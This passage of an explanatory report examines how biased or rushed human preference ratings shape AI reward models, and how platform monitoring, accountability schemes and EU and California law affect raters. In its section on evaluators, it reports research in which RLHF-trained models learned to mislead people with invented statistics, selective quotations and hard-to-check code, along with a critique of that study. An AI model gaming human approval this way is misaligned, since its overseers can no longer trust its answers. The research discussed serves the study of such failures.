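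Suppose careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers by 60% to 40%, but two-fifths of all ratings go to the longer one regardless of quality. The shorter answer then gets three-fifths of 60%, which is 36%, so the longer answer wins. Collecting more ratings would make the company more confident in the wrong result. A majority of 11 ratings would favour the longer answer 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so almost every time. In this example, the shorter answer falls behind once more than a sixth of ratings ignore quality in this way.

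Companies seldom collect 101 ratings of one comparison, but a reward model combines what it learns from thousands of different comparisons. Random ratings give it no pattern to learn, but if raters tend to prefer longer answers, it can learn that preference and apply it to answers that no rater has seen.

The next stage of training can exaggerate that pattern. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores higher, so if raters choose longer answers 64% of the time, the chatbot can learn to write long answers more often than that. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a reward model trained on ratings that leaned towards longer answers. A chatbot trained with it wrote answers substantially longer than those the reward model had learned from, and its use of formatting, such as headings and lists, grew similarly.

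### What happens when researchers add errors

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how random errors in preference data affect a model's performance on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. They treated one large model's scores as the truth, introduced errors into the preferences those scores implied, and trained a smaller model on the result. They then counted how often the smaller model's answers after this training beat its answers from before.

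Moderate noise did limited harm. When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the preferences were wrong. Raters would produce that error rate if they guessed on nine tasks in ten and judged the tenth perfectly, because a guess is right half the time.

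Real collections of human ratings can be very noisy. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public collections ranges from under 4% to almost 48%. Some of this noise is probably honest disagreement, since ambiguous prompts produce more of it.

Gao and colleagues compared errors spread evenly with errors concentrated on close calls, and found that the type of error mattered much less than the rate. But they didn't test errors that systematically favoured a feature such as length.

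In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random rating errors with a shared bias towards shorter answers. They trained a small model on a public collection of human comparisons after reversing some of the labels, either at random or according to length. They tested DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and two methods meant to cope with bad ratings. Dr.DPO gives less weight to comparisons that look mislabelled. GAPO, their own method, gives less weight to comparisons whose effect on training weakens sharply when the model changes slightly.

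The table shows how often each trained model ranked the two answers in a test comparison correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method and type of error | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
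| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 59.8% |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

Reversing a tenth of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by one percentage point, while reversing a tenth by length lowered it by almost twelve. Dr.DPO handled random errors well but did slightly worse than guessing once a fifth of the labels were reversed by length. The figures are slightly noisy, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the gap between random and length-based errors is large for all three methods.

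Simple arithmetic shows how a correction for random errors can make a shared one worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of reversed labels. Applied to shares of ratings, the same idea gives

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the proportion of labels reversed at random. In the first example above, a fifth of the ratings were coin flips, which reverses a tenth of the labels. The formula turns A's 74% back into the correct 80%. If the company in the second example mistook its length-based ratings for coin flips, it would set ε to 0.2. The formula would then turn the shorter answer's 36% into 27%, even further from the true 60%.

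Some errors that raters share are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) systematically shifted graded ratings before training a reward model on them. The model's accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift. This is probably because a uniform shift, unlike a preference for long answers, doesn't depend on any feature of the answers.

### Can a company clean the data afterwards?

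A company can also try to remove bad ratings before training. Gao and colleagues kept only the comparisons with a clear difference in quality, according to the model they treated as the truth. This helped when errors were concentrated in comparisons between responses of similar quality, even though it discarded more than half the data. It did not help when errors were spread evenly, because the clear comparisons then had the same error rate as the rest. A real company would also have to use an imperfect model to decide which comparisons to keep.

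*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public collections. The best method overall removed any comparison in which most of six public reward models gave the higher score to the answer labeled as worse. This raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.0 to 7.3 on a collection from Anthropic and from 6.3 to 8.5 on a collection about safety. Reversing the suspicious labels in the safety collection instead of removing them lowered the score to 3.2, so a company is usually better off discarding a suspicious rating than reversing it.

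But another reward model produced those scores. If reward models share a bias toward long answers, this method will discard the ratings of careful people who preferred short ones, and this may show up as an improvement in the final score.

### What raters fall back on

Even experts often miss the better answer. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality, and they picked the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues also warn that raters may agree only because they rely on the same surface cues, which can be at best loosely related to quality.

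Raters may be tempted to judge an answer by its length, which is sometimes a good cue. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French site for comparing chatbots, warns that a longer answer may really be more complete. Correcting ratings for length can therefore discard useful information along with the bias.

Tone can mislead people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive, agreed with them or were long. It also cites an experiment in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site produced longer but worse answers.

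These studies did not compare rushed raters with unhurried ones, so they do not prove that lack of time makes raters rely on such cues. It is plausible, though, since a rater can see length and formatting at a glance but needs time to find a factual error. A task timer applied to everyone on a project could push them all towards the same cues. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, though there is no data on this yet. Checks on inter-rater agreement would not remove such a shift, because the raters would still agree with one another.

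### When evaluators try hard and still accept wrong answers

Wen and colleagues studied whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while another wrote computer programs. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

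The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to check story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to check programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct verdicts paid more. For a story answer, evaluators earned $3 if their verdict was correct and $1.50 if it was wrong.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted: before training | After training | All verdicts that were wrong: before training | After training |
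|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In the first row, 58.5% of the verdicts after training were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

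Low effort does not explain these mistakes. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers about stories both before and after the models' training. They spent slightly longer on programs after the training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. One supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and the other wrote tangled programs that were hard to check by reading. In one example, a faulty program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

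Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the set-up may explain much of this. They found that the reward models never saw the stories and so could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training saw just the start of each story, and they estimate that 86% to 89% of these fragments lacked the information needed to answer the question.

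Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories, a newer model and revised instructions. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not retrain the models in the other two rows or repeat the tests with human evaluators.

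Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. This reasonably represents a rushed rater, who also has little to judge by except how convincing an answer sounds. Cutting the stories for the model being trained is harder to defend, because it left that model with no reliable way to learn the right answers.

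The study is therefore good evidence that hard-working people can accept persuasive mistakes, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such mistakes. It also did not test the effect of training on rushed ratings, because the people whose judgments were used to train the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

### How much of this could monitoring prevent?

Monitoring can help with errors that raters had time to avoid. Golden questions can expose a rater who clicks at random, but that error harms the trained model least. A rater who always picks the longer answer does more damage, and to catch one, a company needs golden questions in which the longer, more confident answer is the worse one.

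A longer time limit would help raters who don't have time to check the facts, but closer monitoring would not. Other judgments may be too hard even with plenty of time. A rater who cannot follow a program, for example, may need better tools or a more qualified colleague. But the time limit probably caused some of the mistakes about the stories, since groups of people with no time limit had produced the correct answers to those questions.

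A company could run a small trial to find out which problem it has, using comparisons whose answers it already knows. Some raters would work under the usual time limit, some would have the same limit plus a bonus for accuracy, and some would have as long as they wanted. If the bonus improved accuracy, effort was part of the problem. If only the extra time helped, the time limit was the problem. If neither helped, the task was probably too hard for those raters.

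### The case for worrying less about individual raters

A company with millions of ratings can tolerate a lot of random clicking, and it can remove some of the worst ratings by cleaning the data. It can also replace many human ratings with feedback from AI models, which don't get bored or hurry to reach a pay target. In older results that Gao and colleagues collected, AI judges were wrong 15% to 34% of the time on a benchmark where crowd workers were wrong 19% to 37% of the time. Current models are probably better judges than those were.

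AI feedback might also avoid some biases that people share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes chatbots' tendency to agree with users to bias in the preference data rather than a failure of reward modelling. Its analysis therefore supports feedback based on explicit rules or other models. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may become less important as developers rely more on results that software can check, but they point out that people's preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

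The case for AI judges is strong for random errors but weaker for shared ones, because AI judges also rely on shortcuts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges grading medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) points out that AI labels also reflect the preferences of the model that produced them. If a company replaces a thousand raters with one model, it loses the variety that let some of their errors cancel out.

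Specialised projects also can't count on large numbers of raters to offset careless ones, because only a few people may be qualified to judge. If five chemists supply equal numbers of ratings, and one always picks the longer answer while the other four pick the shorter one 60% of the time, the shorter answer is preferred in only 48% of the ratings.

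## Does it matter how monitoring is disclosed, explained and enforced?

Suppose a company finds that one of its five chemists always picks the longer answer. It could show the chemist what was wrong with those answers, ask for written reasons on the next batch, or close the chemist's account. The chemist would probably react very differently to each of these, even though the company is acting on the same record.

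How workers feel about monitoring clearly depends on what employers say about it and what they do with the results. The evidence that these choices also improve the work is weaker, and the experiments involved students, factory workers, forecasters and video-game players rather than AI raters. Having to explain a judgment can make people think harder, but mainly when they know beforehand that they will have to explain it and can't guess what the reader wants to hear.

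### Feedback or punishment

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested whether the stated purpose of monitoring affects how people react to it. In their largest study, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm monitored them. Those who imagined the algorithm expected less autonomy and were more inclined to resist. Both effects were weaker when the researchers said the algorithm was meant to help staff develop rather than to evaluate them.

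Participants only imagined doing the job, so the study shows a change in attitudes and intentions but can't show whether the quality of work changed. The two large meta-analyses disagreed about whether stating a purpose improves performance. A platform that only renames its surveillance "coaching" should therefore not expect better ratings, and raters who later lose work because of the same data will stop believing the label.

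Feedback is more likely to help if raters can learn from it. A rater who chose the answer that said cooked rice keeps for two weeks can learn from a message that explains the mistake and links to the food-safety advice. If the message only reports an activity score of 61%, the rater learns to move the mouse more but not how to judge answers better.

However, feedback on golden questions shows raters which tasks were tests. The platform could keep a separate set of practice questions, explain every mistake on them, and never count those mistakes against anyone. Raters would then have no reason to hide their confusion about the instructions, and the real tests would stay secret.

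### Answering for the reasons or for the result

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for whether their judgment was right, from process accountability, where they answer for how they reached it. A golden question creates outcome accountability, since a rater who guessed correctly scores as well as one who looked up the storage time. Requiring a written justification creates process accountability, at least in principle.

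Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people have to learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. They should also believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how they reached their judgment and has a legitimate reason to ask about it.

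These conditions matter because people have easier ways to satisfy an audience than by criticizing their own views. People who know the audience's views can simply adopt them, while those who don't have to anticipate objections from several directions and so look for weaknesses in their own view. Once people have committed to a choice, it is easiest to defend it. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's earlier work, having to justify a decision already made can worsen many biases instead of prompting self-criticism.

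According to a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, accountability can change how people think or only what they say they think. A manager who reads their explanations sees much the same thing in both cases, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence of careful thought.

### A ten-month test with forecasters

Much of the early research favoured process accountability, on the grounds that pressure for results makes people anxious and less thoughtful. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe gaps in that research. Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, so people had little chance to learn.

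Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, a forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their forecasts as events unfolded. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their results, their reasoning, both or neither.

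Forecasters who were accountable for their results, their reasoning or both were more accurate than those who weren't accountable. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for reasoning did, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters who were accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read their explanations more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for results.

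The process and outcome groups received the same training guidelines, so the difference between them wasn't simply that one group knew better methods. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the particular versions of process and outcome accountability they tested. Someone who favors process accountability could reasonably object that different guidelines would have done better.

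The larger difficulty in applying this to raters is that most preference comparisons are never shown to be right or wrong. Forecasts eventually are, so the forecasters could see their mistakes and adjust. A company can hold raters to account for results only on golden questions, audited tasks and claims that someone can check.

### Asking raters to write down their reasons

Some rating projects ask raters to choose between A and B and then explain the choice in a sentence or two. If raters learn only after choosing that they must explain, they are likely to defend whatever they picked. Someone who chose the two-week answer for its tone can truthfully write that it was "clear, friendly and complete".

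A better form would ask for the evidence first. Before choosing, the rater could list the most important claims in each answer and say which ones they checked and where. This would make it harder to overlook the storage time and give a reviewer something to verify. Hiding the reviewer's own preferences would also help.

If writing reasons takes a rater two extra minutes, it adds about 67 cents to each comparison at $20 an hour. A company could instead warn raters that it will ask for reasons on a random tenth of tasks, without saying which, and the average cost would fall to about seven cents per comparison. Raters would then know before every choice that they might have to explain it. However, a rater could wait until asked and then try to invent reasons, so the reviewer would have to check the reasons against the answers instead of judging how well they are written.

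Asking people for reasons can make their judgments worse in matters of taste. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. The second group may have focused on qualities that were easy to put into words. Raters comparing two poems or jokes could do the same, so written reasons make most sense where a judgment rests on facts or stated requirements.

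### The factory curtains

Constant observation can also stop people from using better methods. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China where managers could see the production lines across an open floor. He placed students on the lines as ordinary workers, and they found that their colleagues had developed faster ways of doing their tasks but switched to the official method when managers approached, because hiding an improvement was easier than explaining it.

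Bernstein then had curtains put up around four randomly chosen lines. Over the next five months, output on those lines rose by about 10% to 15%. Behind the curtains, workers could try out improvements, show them to each other and move between tasks when someone fell behind. Four lines are a small sample, but the students' observations make the explanation credible.

Activity software can affect a rater at home much as a passing manager would. Salomons, the worker described earlier, nudged his mouse while he read to protect his productivity score. Raters might also avoid useful habits that look suspicious in a log, such as reading a long answer on paper. Bernstein's result is a good reason not to make all raters work in the same visible way.

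The factory study does not show that unobserved raters would produce better judgments. The curtains hid a whole team from its managers, but workers could still see each other, so they could teach one another and notice careless work. Raters at home usually have no such team. The factory could also still count the working phones that came off each line. A company that can't measure good judgment won't know whether a rater's hidden method is a clever checklist or a chatbot.

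### Does it matter whether a person or a program gives the score?

Schlund and Zitek also ran smaller experiments in which people generated ideas. Participants did worse, and criticised the surveillance more, when they believed an algorithm was monitoring them than when they believed a person was. This suggests that automated scoring would have similar effects on rating platforms. An experiment with working software and real pay had more complicated results.

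In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft. Each had three ten-minute attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. A manager then rated each player as beginner (no bonus), intermediate (a 20-cent bonus) or advanced (a 50-cent bonus). The manager was another player, another player with advice from software, or one of two programs. One program used rules about how quickly a player should progress, and the other was trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos.

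| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| A person with advice from the rule-based program | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| The rule-based program | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| The program trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| The players themselves, beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢, if paid on this basis |

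The rule-based program paid about 40% less than human managers, yet players did not find it noticeably less fair or lose much motivation. Players tended to feel unfairly treated when a person rated them below their own estimate, but reacted less strongly when the program did. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to read disrespect into a program's rating, and warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

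The 40% figure may make the players look more tolerant than they were. The rule-based program gave fewer beginner ratings than human managers did, and it usually rated players as intermediate, which is how most had described themselves. It saved money mainly by almost never awarding the top bonus, and because players couldn't talk to one another, they had no easy way to learn that others were earning more. The program trained on videos rated players as beginners nearly half the time and paid about 60% less than human managers, and players under it did report less fairness and motivation.

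Dong and colleagues point out that in many earlier experiments, researchers only pretended that software was judging people, and that people may dislike the idea of being judged by software more than the experience. Their own participants were mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes, which is very different from relying on a platform to pay rent. The results still give platforms a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that an automated score is accurate.

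### Who turns the work down

Monitoring can drive away good raters before they start work. Chen Liang and colleagues found in *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* (2023) that online workers were less willing to accept a job the more intensely it was monitored. Burbano and Chiles's data-entry workers were also less likely to attempt the bonus task after being threatened with monitoring, although many of those who didn't attempt it may have been planning to cheat.

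Neither study tested whether the most skilled people are the first to leave. This is plausible, because a programmer or lawyer usually has other ways to earn money. The evidence from raters consists of individual cases, such as Salomons's refusal of reading tasks and an xAI tutor's reported resignation over Hubstaff.

Suppose 100 people apply for a project, and ten of them intend to cheat. A screen-recording requirement deters five of the cheats and nine of the 90 honest applicants. The share of cheats among the remaining applicants falls from 10% to just under 6%. But if the nine honest people who left include three of the project's five chemists, the company has probably made its chemistry ratings worse. It could check whether the requirement drives away qualified people by offering the project with and without it and comparing the qualifications of those who accept.

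### Explaining a score and correcting it

Lansing reports that the California study of workplace surveillance drew on the experiences of 25 workers. Some had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to speak to about it. The study recommends giving workers a right to appeal and the ability to see and correct their data.

Appeals matter most when honest people greatly outnumber cheats, because even a fairly good detector will then flag many honest people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagging people who often switched tabs would have caught about 52% of suspected chatbot users and about 12% of everyone else. At those rates, a platform with 1,000 raters, 80 of whom used a chatbot, would flag about 42 of them and about 110 others, so more than 70% of the flagged raters would be innocent.

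A reviewer who looks only at the same log would probably confirm most of those accusations. The reviewer has to look at the work itself to correct them, and might ask the rater to explain a few recent judgments or complete some new ones. This kind of review costs more than an automatic suspension but much less than replacing a scarce expert.

Appeals can also reveal mistakes in the tests. If several raters with good records contest the same golden question, its official answer may well be wrong. Without appeals, the platform would see only that good raters had failed it.

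Platforms reasonably worry that explanations help people game the score. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found fewer mistakes when they knew exactly how many they needed. But a platform can tell raters that it uses hidden tests, what kinds of mistake the tests cover and what may happen if they fail, without revealing which questions are tests. If people can game a score once they know in general terms what it measures, as they could with a count of mouse movements, it probably measures the wrong thing.

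### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, turns much of this into legal rights. It covers work done in the EU through a digital platform, including entirely online work, even if the platform is based elsewhere. Its rules on automated management protect freelancers as well as employees, including people whom a platform hires through an intermediary.

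Outlier appears to fit the directive's definition of a platform, since it organises paid work for outside customers and uses automated systems to monitor or manage the people who do it. The directive would therefore cover a freelance rater in Vienna but not one in Nairobi on the same platform. An AI company that employs tutors to rate its own model may fall outside the definition, because no outside customer has requested the work.

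Platforms must tell people in writing, by their first working day, what kinds of data they monitor, why, and who receives the data. They must also disclose the main factors behind automated decisions, the relative weight of those factors, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing to pay for work. Platforms would therefore have to disclose that they use hidden tests, but the rules don't require them to reveal which tasks are tests.

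Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the person affected written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. That person can ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. If the decision violated the person's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The right to reasons and a review also applies when an automated system leads a platform to refuse payment.

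The directive bans some monitoring outright. Platforms may not process data about a person's emotional state or private conversations, or collect personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Screenshots that capture private messages could therefore breach the directive even if the rater agreed to the recording. Platforms also may not identify people by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The directive appears to allow checking that a rater matches their own identity document, but it could rule out comparing all raters' faces to find one person behind several accounts.

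The directive also requires platforms to provide a private channel for people to contact each other and forbids them to monitor it. Raters could use it to share better methods, as the workers did behind Bernstein's curtains, although some would doubtless share golden questions too.

Close monitoring may also change a rater's legal status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Courts and officials must consider automated monitoring when they decide this. Regulators can fine breaches of the data rules up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

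Most raters in the EU can't yet use these rights. A directive normally binds private companies only once a country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four of the 27 member states missed it. The four appear to be Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, which are listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

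The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that about half of the countries without a law were debating one, while France was still drafting its own. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints against Scale AI, only Italy had met the deadline. The complaints rest on the GDPR, which already applies throughout the EU.

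### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four workplace technology laws on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Two of them have little to do with how companies judge raters. SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in their notices of certain mass layoffs caused by AI, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

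SB 947, the most relevant of the four, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and must drop the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the employee in writing when it announces the decision, and describe the employee's own data on request. These duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

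The human check may be weak in practice. The reviewer can use work samples or witness interviews, but can also rely on the same data that produced the score. If software suspends a rater over screenshots, a manager could confirm the decision by looking at the same screenshots. The law also gives employees no formal right of appeal, only a person to contact.

Earlier versions went further. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill partly because it required employers to warn workers before using such systems, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). The June 2026 version of SB 947 required an independent investigation and covered independent contractors and the closing of their accounts (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026), but the final duties protect only employees.

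A tutor on xAI's payroll in California would therefore have these rights from July 2027. A freelance rater would first have to show that they legally count as an employee. California generally presumes that workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise, so some freelancers could succeed, but they might have to go to court. The penalty for breaking SB 947 is $500 per violation, and courts can also award damages.

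CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the fourth law is narrow. The law stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. It still allows continuous time tracking, which it counts as workplace surveillance, and ordinary screen recording.

| What happens to the rater | Platform Work Directive, once in national law | California's four 2026 laws |
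|---|---|---|
| A score leads to suspension | A person must decide, give written reasons and answer a request for review | For employees, a person must corroborate the score and the employer must give notice |
| An automated system leads to refusal of pay | Written reasons and a right to review | No specific rule, unless the refusal counts as discipline |
| Software records the screen | Legal with disclosure, but not for private conversations or time off | Still legal |
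| Software infers the rater's mood | Banned | Banned for employees if the tool uses AI |
| A timer allows too little time | No "undue pressure" on raters who count as employees | No specific rule |

Even in the EU, a freelance rater has little protection against a timer that is too short. The directive's ban on undue pressure covers only people in an employment relationship. A freelancer would have a right to know how the platform uses the timer, and to a review if they lose pay because of it, but no right to the ten minutes a careful comparison takes.
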